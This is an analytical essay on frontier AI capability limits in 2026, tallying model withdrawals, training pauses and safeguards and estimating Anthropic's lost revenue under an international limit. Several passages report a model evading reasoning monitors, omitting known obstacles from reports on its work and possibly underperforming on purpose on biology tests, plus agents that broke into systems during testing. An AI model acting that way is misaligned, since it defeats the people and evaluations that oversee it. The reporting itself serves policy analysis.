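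Anthropic may have gained from the wait. In thezvi's opinion, its Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available until GPT-6.2 came out. Anthropic's sales rose in October. But Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, before OpenAI cancelled anything, so it would have won customers anyway.

OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public until next year, a decision the Los Angeles Times linked to growing safety risks. If that is right, the delay may have been the most expensive result of the summer's incidents, although OpenAI could still seek private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

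On the day that news of the cancellation broke, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model for office work and programming. Its hacking ability had come close to that of the company's stronger models, so Anthropic gave a Sonnet model the hacking safeguards for the first time, restricting high-risk requests and passing some of them to another model. The price stayed at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and Anthropic said the model was at least 30% faster than the last one. The safeguards had begun with the most expensive models and reached a cheaper one within about four months of Fable's launch. Anthropic hadn't published a hacking threshold for either.

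### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has sold to outsiders while rating it High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates both Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in hacking and High in biology, but it rated Sol below High in self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card on the five tests behind Astra's self-improvement rating, which include making calculations run faster on an OpenAI chip and improving an already trained language model on a fixed budget.

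The new High rating in self-improvement changed little for buyers. OpenAI's framework calls only for stronger security at that level, and the company added monitoring and tighter containment for its own research agents. It went further on hacking than it had with GPT-6 Astra, planning at launch to offer reduced refusals only to a smaller group with separate approval, under a programme called Daybreak Red.

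OpenAI also reported signs that GPT-6.2 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more awareness that it was being tested. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is uncomfortably close to the fault in GPT-6.1, though OpenAI judged that the new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests.

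The models' biology scores barely rose, and some fell. thezvi suspects that Astra detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. If so, its ratings could be too low, and OpenAI could be selling a model above a threshold without knowing it. A simpler possible explanation is that the tests are noisy, since outside testers disagreed about biology.

It is too early to know how well GPT-6.2 Astra has sold. OpenAI advertised it for financial modeling and scientific work, and said it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. The Critical rating evidently didn't stop OpenAI from presenting the model as its best product.

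### Anthropic's delays

A week later, the American news site Axios reported that both companies had unreleased models far ahead of anything on sale, and that staff found some of them hard to control. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) says the employees Axios interviewed thought some of these models might never reach the public. Options under discussion included keeping them inside the companies, offering them only for particular kinds of work, and stopping the training of stronger ones. Neither company had decided on any of these for its whole next generation of models.

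On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays the company had already accepted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Reaching a danger level affected products in one case. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse, which weren't yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei gave no end date for the pause on releases.

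The other delay affected pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Johnson treats the six weeks as a delay to the release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the pre-training delay from the release delay, and Amodei's words support that distinction. Amodei said no incident had prompted the move. Anthropic wanted to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

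Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training of a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property. This could be the same delay, since the purpose and length are similar, but Hindustan Times describes it as a pause that was already over. The table below counts it once.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers can still buy every current Claude model for now. Anthropic used the delay to move more than 100 additional technical staff to safety work and to set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week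 delay would use up nearly half of it.

The company also plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to develop later ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview were 134 days apart. At that pace, researchers would be unable to use the newest model for about a tenth of the time before its successor arrived.

Anthropic hasn't put a price on any of this. Suppose that its next model would raise sales by a tenth. At a run rate of $81 billion, a six-week delay would put off

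0.1 × 81 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ $0.9 billion.

Investors didn't seem to mind the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news. The Greek edition of HuffPost, citing the Financial Times, put the rise at 8%, to $99. The company was then worth about $1.3 trillion, so the rise added nearly $100 billion, about 100 times the sales in the example.

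The rise in the share price suggests that investors didn't expect a six-week delay to seriously harm the business. But a share price can move for many reasons in a day. The same essay called for laws that would slow down Anthropic's rivals too, and investors may have been relieved that the delay was so short.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the first known model at each new danger level and later cases that set a precedent. It leaves out many models, such as GPT-6 Sol, that inherited their safeguards from an earlier one. "Company's judgement" means the developer acted on a worry about a model's abilities without a published threshold for them.

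| Case | What set it off | Measure | How long | What customers had instead | Commercial effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Published threshold (biology) | Safeguards, tighter security | No end date | Opus 4 without weapons help | None visible |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Published threshold (biology) | Safeguards | No end date | The agent without weapons help | None visible |
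| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Published threshold (hacking) | Safeguards, tiered access | No end date | The model with some hacking requests blocked | None visible |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Company's judgement (hacking) | Restricted access | About two months | Opus 4.7 | Unknown, but total sales rose steeply |
| Claude Fable 5 launch, June 9 | Company's judgement (mainly hacking and research biology) | Safeguards | Still in force, but narrower | Opus 4.8 for flagged requests | Some sales probably lost |
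| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Government order | Withdrawal | 18 days | Opus 4.8 | Perhaps $0.3 billion |
| GPT-5.6, June | Government requirement | Limited release | Until July | Earlier OpenAI models | Unknown |
| OpenAI training, August | Incident | Training pause | Two weeks or more | All current models | None visible |
| Anthropic training, summer | Incident | Partial training pause | Several weeks | All current models | Unknown |
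| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Published threshold (hacking) | Safeguards, tiered access | No end date | Astra without advanced hacking help | None visible |
| OpenAI training, September 20 | Incident | Training pause | 11 days | All current models | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Behaviour in tests | Cancelled release | Successor after 50 days | GPT-6 Astra and Sol models | Possible loss of ground to Anthropic |
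| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 28 | Company's judgement (hacking) | Safeguards | No end date | Another model for flagged requests | None visible |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | Published thresholds (hacking, biology, self-improvement) | Safeguards, tiered access, monitoring | No end date | Astra with hacking refusals | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, autumn | Company's judgement (misuse) | Withholding | No end date given | Current Claude models | "Costly", but no figure |
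| Anthropic's next pre-training, November | Security and alignment | Training delay | At least six weeks | Current Claude models | Some revenue put off |

Sorting the 16 cases by cause and by what customers lost gives these counts:

| What set it off | Some uses | A whole model | Nothing yet, but later models may slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Company's judgement | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
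| Government | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Incident, behaviour or security | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **4** | **16** |

In all five cases involving a published threshold, customers lost only some uses of a model. In five other cases, they lost a whole model or had to wait for it, for a mixture of reasons. The zero in the top row, for whole models withheld under a published threshold, is the most important number here and also the least certain. Amodei's reason for holding back new models was that the safeguards weren't ready for their abilities, which is the reasoning behind a threshold. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking but has two for biology, and he didn't specify which kind of misuse worried him. If it was biology, a published threshold may have kept whole models off the market at least once.

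The table may also understate the effect of thresholds because it covers each model only from its announcement. Developers usually prepare safeguards before a launch, so a threshold can delay a product before customers hear of it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6 Astra would have come out in July without the work on its safeguards. All 16 cases also come from two companies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by Google's and Meta's models during testing, so other developers had similar reasons to hold something back.

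Losing a model did less harm to customers than it might seem, because they could always buy a slightly weaker one. A programmer who lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening could continue with Opus 4.8 or switch to OpenAI. The seller faced a greater risk, since a customer who switched might not come back. Customers would have been much worse off if every developer had lost its best model on the same day.

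Limits on some uses can also reduce a product's usefulness more than a short withdrawal does. The Fable suspension lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's hacking classifiers have been running since June and still lower Fable's score on a coding test by several points. A programmer who relies on Fable for security work has lost more to the classifiers than to the government's order.

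## How much revenue would an international capability limit reach?

No limit so far has applied to every developer at once. An international limit would, so customers who lost one company's best model couldn't simply buy a rival's. Anthropic is the best company to use for estimating the lost revenue, because its prospectus gives far more financial detail than its rivals publish. On the assumptions below, a limit that required only safeguards would cost it about 2% of its revenue. It would lose about 11% if all developers went a year without new releases, and about 40% if they all withdrew their recent models. These figures are illustrative, and the last two could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

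### The calculation

For each model above the threshold, the lost revenue is

R × b × m,

where

- R is the revenue that the model earns, or would have earned, in the period;
- b is the share of that revenue that comes from uses the limit blocks;
- m is the share of the blocked spending that customers do not move to a permitted model.

Adding up R × b × m for every model above the threshold gives the revenue lost. Adding up R alone gives the revenue exposed, meaning everything earned by products that the limit applies to, however lightly. If a model earns $1 billion, the limit blocks a tenth of its use and customers move three-quarters of the blocked work elsewhere, the exposed revenue is $1 billion and the lost revenue is

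1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = $0.025 billion, or $25 million.

The shares are measured by value, so a customer who moves a $100 job to a permitted model that costs $50 has moved half the spending. If a rival sells the permitted model, the original company loses the sale but the industry does not.

The calculation leaves out customers who stop buying permitted uses too, as some may have done over Fable 5's data-retention rule.

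### How new the revenue is

More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The revenue itself was first reported as $16.8 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives $16.956 billion from the amended prospectus. Models released since the end of March, a period that begins with Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, therefore earned at least

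0.8 × 16.956 ≈ $13.6 billion

in a single quarter.

That percentage measures how quickly customers switch to new versions, not how much extra they pay for new abilities. A programmer who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 counts as a buyer of a recent model, even if Opus 4.6 would have done the job. The $13.6 billion is therefore the revenue exposed to a limit, and how much of it Anthropic would lose depends on what the limit requires.

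### Safeguards on a few per cent of use

Suppose that the limit had been in force in the third quarter, that all the recent models were above the threshold, and that safeguards blocked 5% of their use by value. Flagged requests went to a model at half the price, so m is 0.5. Anthropic would have lost

13.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = $0.34 billion,

or 2% of the quarter's revenue. If safeguards blocked 2% of use, the loss would be $0.14 billion, and if they blocked 10%, $0.68 billion. The blocked share is hard to pin down, because flags fall unevenly on long coding sessions.

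Anthropic had classifiers on several of these models in the third quarter, so its reported revenue already reflects some of this loss. An international rule that copied its existing safeguards would cost it less than 2% of its revenue, and might help it by imposing the same costs on rivals.

### A year without new releases

If developers stopped releasing new models but kept selling the current ones, customers would lose nothing on the first day. The revenue at risk would be what the unreleased models would have earned.

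Assume that without the limit Anthropic's sales would grow by 10% a quarter, far below the 47% of the third quarter. It would then earn $86.6 billion between October 2026 and September 2027. Going by the 80% figure, models released during that year would earn 80% of revenue from its second quarter onwards. For the opening quarter, 40% is a guess. The exposed revenue in billions is

0.4 × 18.7 + 0.8 × (20.5 + 22.6 + 24.8) ≈ $62 billion.

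Customers would keep spending most of that on the models they already had. If sales still grew by 5% a quarter as existing models spread to more offices, Anthropic's revenue would be $76.7 billion, about $10 billion (11%) less than without the limit. If both growth rates were twice as high, the limit would reduce its revenue by about $23 billion, or 21%.

Price competition could make the loss much larger. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. If the leaders stopped advancing, the followers could catch up well within the year. The Chinese company Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had to halve its prices for the last two quarters and the lower prices brought in no extra work, the loss would rise to about $30 billion, or 35%.

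That figure looks too high for two reasons. Followers may slow down when the leaders do, because some of them train on the leaders' answers. Lower prices also increase usage. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total AI spending if usage kept growing at its current pace. But usage may be growing that fast partly because the models keep improving, and a freeze would stop the improvement. Also, only the seller loses from a price cut, since buyers get the same work for less.

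Anthropic could recover some of the lost revenue by using its research chips to serve customers. It is so short of computing power that in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. A company that kept training during the freeze wouldn't free those chips, but it could release a better model when the freeze ended, so some of its sales would be delayed rather than lost.

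### Withdrawing models already on sale

If every developer had withdrawn the models released since the end of March, b would be 1 for those models, and the result would depend entirely on how much customers would have spent on older models.

Anthropic's first-quarter results give a pessimistic estimate of the loss. Anthropic and its rivals sold only the older models then, and Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion. If its revenue had fallen back to that level in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost $12.2 billion, or 72% of that quarter's revenue, which implies an m of about 0.9. The true loss would probably be smaller, because by the summer Anthropic had many more customers and more computing power to serve them. Many of those customers had built their work around an agent and would have kept paying for Opus 4.6. With m at 0.5, Anthropic would have lost $6.8 billion, or 40%.

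The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June probably cost far less than this, because it was short and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale.

### One company or all of them

Each loss would be larger if Anthropic acted alone. If it blocked a security tester's request, the tester could take the whole job to OpenAI, so the safeguards would cost Anthropic up to $0.68 billion a quarter instead of $0.34 billion. If only Anthropic withdrew its recent models, customers would have little reason to settle for Opus 4.6, and m might be 0.95.

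If Anthropic released no models for a year and its sales shrank by 20% a quarter as customers moved to newer models elsewhere, its revenue would be $40 billion instead of $86.6 billion. The table gives the results, with the share of the period's revenue in brackets.

| Limit | Period | Revenue exposed | Lost if all developers stop | Lost if Anthropic stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on 5% of use | Third quarter of 2026 | $13.6 billion | $0.3 billion (2%) | $0.7 billion (4%) |
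| No new releases | October 2026 to September 2027 | $62 billion | $10 billion (11%) | $47 billion (54%) |
| Withdrawal of recent models | Third quarter of 2026 | $13.6 billion | $6.8 billion (40%) | $12.9 billion (76%) |

The 20% shrinkage is the weakest assumption in the table. According to thezvi, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because its models were less popular, yet its sales still grew by almost half. Customers may therefore leave more slowly than the table assumes, though a year without a new model would give them much more reason to leave than one weak quarter did.

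When one company stops alone, most of its lost sales go to its competitors, so the industry loses little revenue and the dangerous ability stays on the market. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warns investors its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. But on the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Less than two weeks later, he announced the six-week delay to pre-training, which Anthropic began without waiting for other companies.

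Investors probably couldn't stop a longer delay. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes, so holders of the public shares cannot outvote them, as The Tech Portal points out. The company could still run short of money, though.

If an international agreement left out one country with a strong developer, the signatories' companies would suffer some of the losses in the right-hand column. Customers would move their blocked work to that country, and the signatories would need to police imports of AI services to prevent this.

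OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, so OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion. If OpenAI depends on recent models as much as Anthropic does, which is a guess, safeguards would have cost the two companies about $0.5 billion in the quarter, and a joint withdrawal would have cost them about $10.8 billion. Including Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would raise both figures.

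### Height and time

The revenue a limit would reach depends on where its capability threshold is set. A threshold above every model now on sale would reach no current revenue. One that covered only Fable 5.1 and its unrestricted version, Mythos 5.1, might reach a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, if Fable's share is about that large. A threshold at the level where Anthropic first applied its biology safeguards, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, would probably cover nearly everything the company sells.

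But a low line can cost very little. Anthropic's most efficient weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. If a limit required only those, and customers moved none of the blocked work, the loss on $17 billion of exposed revenue would be

17 × 0.0005 = $0.0085 billion,

or $8.5 million a quarter.

A fixed threshold covers more models over time as they improve. Suppose governments set a threshold just above the best model on sale in October 2026 and required safeguards on any model that crossed it. In this scenario, a flagship crosses it in January 2027, and mid-priced and open models cross it four months later.

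| Date | Models above the line | Share of Anthropic's revenue exposed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | None | 0% |
| January 2027 | One new flagship | Close to 0% at launch |
| May 2027 | Flagships, with the first mid-priced and open models | Perhaps 25% |
| November 2027 | Almost every model released since May | Over 80% |

The dates are invented, but the speed is based on how quickly Anthropic's customers change models. A limit that covered none of a company's sales when governments signed it could cover most of them about a year later. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit as defences improved, but each time they would have to agree that the defences had improved enough.

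Models could also cross the limit sooner. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI research, which it now describes as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A treaty that copied that threshold might start to constrain AI development within months.

Falling prices indicate how fast an ability spreads once a flagship has it. In Morningstar's data, the price of processing text with AI fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late October 2026, halving about every four months. At that pace, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $150 in a year and $20 in two years. This is a market-wide price, so part of the fall may come from customers choosing smaller models, and the price of a fixed ability may have fallen by more or less. In AISI's Zero Energy test, which holds the task fixed, the cost of a typical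 successful attack fell by about 60% between two OpenAI models released less than three months apart.

Open models change how a limit would affect revenue. The developer platform Vercel reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic must have earned nearly twice as much per unit of text as the open models, and probably more, because other closed models also took some of the traffic and spending. Vercel's customers are developers who can switch models easily, so the wider market probably uses open models less.

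A limit that reached open models would thus affect a lot of use but relatively little revenue. It would have to apply before a model's release, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. After release, some customers who lost access to a paid model would run the free open one instead, which would increase sellers' losses while leaving the capability available.

### Bills that assume growth

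Lost revenue would hurt Anthropic more than the percentages suggest, because it has already promised to spend the money. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, customers mostly pay for what they use while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash and at risk of default. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*. If a limit began tomorrow, Anthropic would already have ordered most of next year's capacity.

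Published totals for these promises range from $417 billion to over $900 billion, mainly because they count different contracts. In *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, written for the New York Times, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) added up the contracts in the first version of the prospectus.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Yeni Şafak | Rent for chips and servers, promised since late 2025, that Anthropic owes whatever happens to its business |
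| About $450 billion | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel |
| Up to $807 billion | Muppidi and Hirsch | All the contracts they counted, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases in the amended prospectus, including deals signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | Mint | Long-term purchase commitments and leases, from a later count |
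| Another $150 billion to $175 billion | Mint | Deals with no fixed dollar amount, which the $900.9 billion leaves out |

The larger totals include payments Anthropic may not have to make. It can end its SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Other payments depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But the $110 billion agreement with Amazon runs to 2036, and Anthropic owes that money even if it doesn't use the computers.

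Timing matters more than the total. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. (That second figure happens to be close to the Wall Street Journal's total for cloud agreements, but it counts something else.) Taking away the first year leaves about $378 billion over the following 38 months, or nearly $120 billion a year. Computing cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter, 58% of its revenue. To keep that proportion, it would need sales of

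120 ÷ 0.58 ≈ $207 billion a year,

about two and a half times its October run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic has signed contracts that make sense only if sales keep growing strongly, and it tells investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Anthropic could survive a joint one-year pause on releases. In the example above, it would earn $76.7 billion and owe $69.8 billion, which leaves little for salaries. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion more from selling shares.

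A lasting withdrawal would be much harder for Anthropic to bear. If sales fell to the first-quarter level, about $19 billion a year, its bills would exceed revenue by $51 billion in the first year and by about $100 billion a year after that. Its cash would run out in under three years, even without counting salaries. Anthropic could try to cancel contracts or rent out its spare computers. It would find tenants more easily if it had withdrawn alone, because after a joint withdrawal every developer would have spare computers.

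The suppliers would lose money too. Equipment leases linked to the chipmaker Broadcom account for about $161 billion of Anthropic's commitments, and Google's cloud for about $121 billion. Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet and four other technology companies also bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. A limit that cut Anthropic's sales could therefore reduce both their orders and the value of those shares. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of this kind if AI proves less profitable than expected, with falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. A treaty could make profits disappointing, but so could ordinary competition.

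### The wider economy

Lost sales of AI models would be only a small part of what a slowdown might cost. The research firm IDC estimates the cumulative worldwide economic impact of AI through 2031 at $22.5 trillion, and Anthropic tells investors that this is probably too low. For comparison, the world economy produced $118 trillion last year. IDC estimated the effect of AI, so using its figure to estimate the cost of limiting AI takes further assumptions.

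If the $22.5 trillion covers 2026 to 2031 and the yearly impact rises by the same amount each year from zero in 2025, the final year would account for 6/21 of the total, or $6.4 trillion. Delaying every effect of AI by one year would push that final year's impact past 2031 and cost the world $6.4 trillion by then.

A limit on frontier models would delay much less than that. Offices could keep adopting the models already on sale, which many have barely begun to do. If a fifth of the impact depended on models that developers haven't released yet, a one-year delay would cost about $1.3 trillion, more than 100 times the $10 billion that Anthropic would lose in the example of a joint year without releases. The fifth is a guess, and a firm selling shares has an incentive to quote a large estimate of its market. The $1.3 trillion also leaves out the value of the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.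 Karnofsky's tripwires start at catastrophes costing $10 billion, and a limit would have to prevent about 130 of that size, or a few far larger ones, to offset the cost of the delay.

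## What does the overlap do to the claim that only dangerous systems are bound?

The claim that only dangerous systems are bound remains true by definition despite the overlap, and a count of models will support it for some months after a limit begins. Commercially, it holds only for mild limits, which require safeguards but allow companies to keep selling the model.

### Dangerous systems, harmless uses

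A limit that starts at a stated level of hacking skill covers only models that reach that level, so the claim that only dangerous systems are bound is true by definition. But the same models are the best at repairing software, which matters a great deal to customers. A limit on help with known weapons stops few honest requests, but most people who ask a model to find a software flaw want to fix it. A hacking limit can therefore cover only dangerous systems while nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless.

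The kind of limit matters too. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a capability threshold, which takes account of a model's safeguards as well as its abilities, from a red line, which makes certain abilities unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds. If a model reliably finds unknown flaws in software, both limits may cover it, but a capability threshold lets the developer sell it once the safeguards are good enough. A red line bars anyone from selling it, even to programmers who would have used it to repair their code.

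Read as a definition, the claim that only dangerous systems are bound fails for some of Anthropic's limits. The company restricted some models it had judged to be below its thresholds, and it restricted others over hacking, where it had no published threshold to apply. A treaty with a fixed test would not have covered those models, but one that also covered any model whose developer couldn't rule out the ability would again bind models not shown to be dangerous.

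### How long the count stays low

A threshold set above the best existing models covers almost nothing when governments sign, but rival and open models soon catch up with the first one to cross it, so within about a year the threshold could cover most of what companies sell.

Governments can keep the number of restricted models low by raising the threshold, but they then have to explain why a model they considered dangerous last year is now acceptable. Better defences would be a good reason, but companies will argue hardest that everybody now sells such a model, which is a bad one.

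The number of systems bound also depends on whether testing counts as a limit. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He compares this to American aviation regulation. Aviation regulators examine every new airliner but ground only a few, so under his plan many more models would face testing than a ban.

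### One model, many abilities

A weapons threshold can hurt commerce even though weapons help has no market, because a frontier model combines all its abilities in a single product. If a model reached OpenAI's Critical level in biology, the required halt would also delay the next coding agent and office assistant. The commercial reading can therefore fail even where dangerous and paid abilities don't overlap.

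Safeguards avoid this because they can apply to only some of a model's uses. Anthropic would lose an estimated 2% of its revenue if a limit requires safeguards and about 40% if all developers withdraw their recent models, though the threshold could be worded identically in both cases. The sovereignty argument therefore works for a treaty that requires only safeguards, but a treaty that can order a halt requires much more of its signatories than its short list of abilities suggests.

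### How the public argument changes its meaning

People on both sides switch between the readings, often without noticing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Commercial advantage here is a company's position relative to its rivals. If all companies slow down equally, none of them falls behind, but they may all sell less than they would have. A quick reader could think Amodei means that pacing would cost companies nothing, but he evidently doesn't believe that, since he wrote in November that Anthropic had given up revenue.

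Amodei's June proposal could be misread in a similar way. He wants the government to be able to block models only over the four risks. But hacking and automated research both draw on coding, the ability that sells best, so limits on those risks can affect many products. Amodei doesn't claim that the effect would be narrow, but a legislator who hears "four specific risks" might easily assume it.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published in July 2026, employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing "automated AI development". This request does not itself limit any system. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it is a request to prepare for coordination, not to change speed now. Fortune (2026) calls the wording "notably careful and slightly vague", while Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as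 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the letter as part of the momentum for a slowdown.

Opponents tend to reason in the other direction, from who profits to whether the danger is real. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises the question "Cui bono?" and argues that Amodei's proposals would greatly benefit Anthropic. That may be right, but a safety rule can help the companies it covers and still address a real danger, as aircraft safety rules do.

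### The critics' case

The critics' best argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that the same capability limit is a small expense for a closed developer and close to a ban for an open one. A company that runs its own model can meet the limit with classifiers and vetting, but a developer whose model people can download can't rely on either. The overlap between hacking and coding skills makes this worse, because an open developer can't remove the dangerous skill without losing much of what makes its model useful.

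The American Conservative questions whether open models are the real target of such rules. Anthropic denies that, and Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", though it did call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Even if the denial is sincere, the rules still have an unequal effect. The magazine also expects heavy regulation to stifle new companies. That worry is weaker, because Amodei's testing rule would apply only above a compute threshold and leave small developers alone, though it would raise costs for newcomers trying to compete at the frontier.

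Critics also suspect collusion. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rival labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

The suspicion has a sound economic basis. Cartels tend to break down because each member can gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so a lasting cartel needs a way to catch cheats. The American Conservative notes that railway companies lobbied for published rates, which exposed any member that undercut the others. A pacing agreement also needs a way to catch cheats, because a company that secretly trained a stronger model would win customers. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in companies,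 with the kind of access that employees have. Evaluators who can verify a slowdown adopted for safety can also enforce one meant to protect profits.

The magazine adds that pacing would let companies cut spending without fear of losing their place. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. Computing cost it $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of that went on training, which is a guess, a joint year without training would free capacity worth about

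9.9 ÷ 3 × 4 ≈ $13 billion,

compared with an estimated $10 billion in lost sales. Anthropic must pay for most of its capacity anyway, so the gain would depend on selling the freed part to customers. A joint freeze might thus cost Anthropic little or even pay. That supports the suspicion, but it also undermines the objection that the industry couldn't afford to stop.

Some of Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the cartel theory. It delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which a company interested only in restricting joint output would avoid. But The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* notes that Anthropic released what it called its best model ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

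Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to who would be in charge, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Karnofsky's 2024 tripwires are among the clearest statements of the case for narrow limits. None of this makes the tripwires wrong, but it's a good reason to have people without such ties choose the thresholds.

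The United States and China each fear that a safety limit would hold back their own industry. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". But in September the White House sponsored an accord with the large developers that, as Amodei acknowledges, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

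### The supporters' case

Supporters of limits see the overlap as a reason to have them. If nobody paid for a dangerous ability, developers could leave it out without losing money, and a rule would hardly be necessary. But customers do pay for coding, so every developer moves towards the hacking threshold whether it wants to or not. Amodei's September essay calls this a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Axios reports a growing consensus among the companies that no laboratory can slow down alone. On this view, companies are least likely to limit themselves where doing so would lose them the most money.

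Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

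Supporters also stress that most measures leave products on sale. Amodei says pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, not halting training or technical progress. The record so far supports him, since in all five cases where a model reached a published threshold, customers lost only some of its uses.

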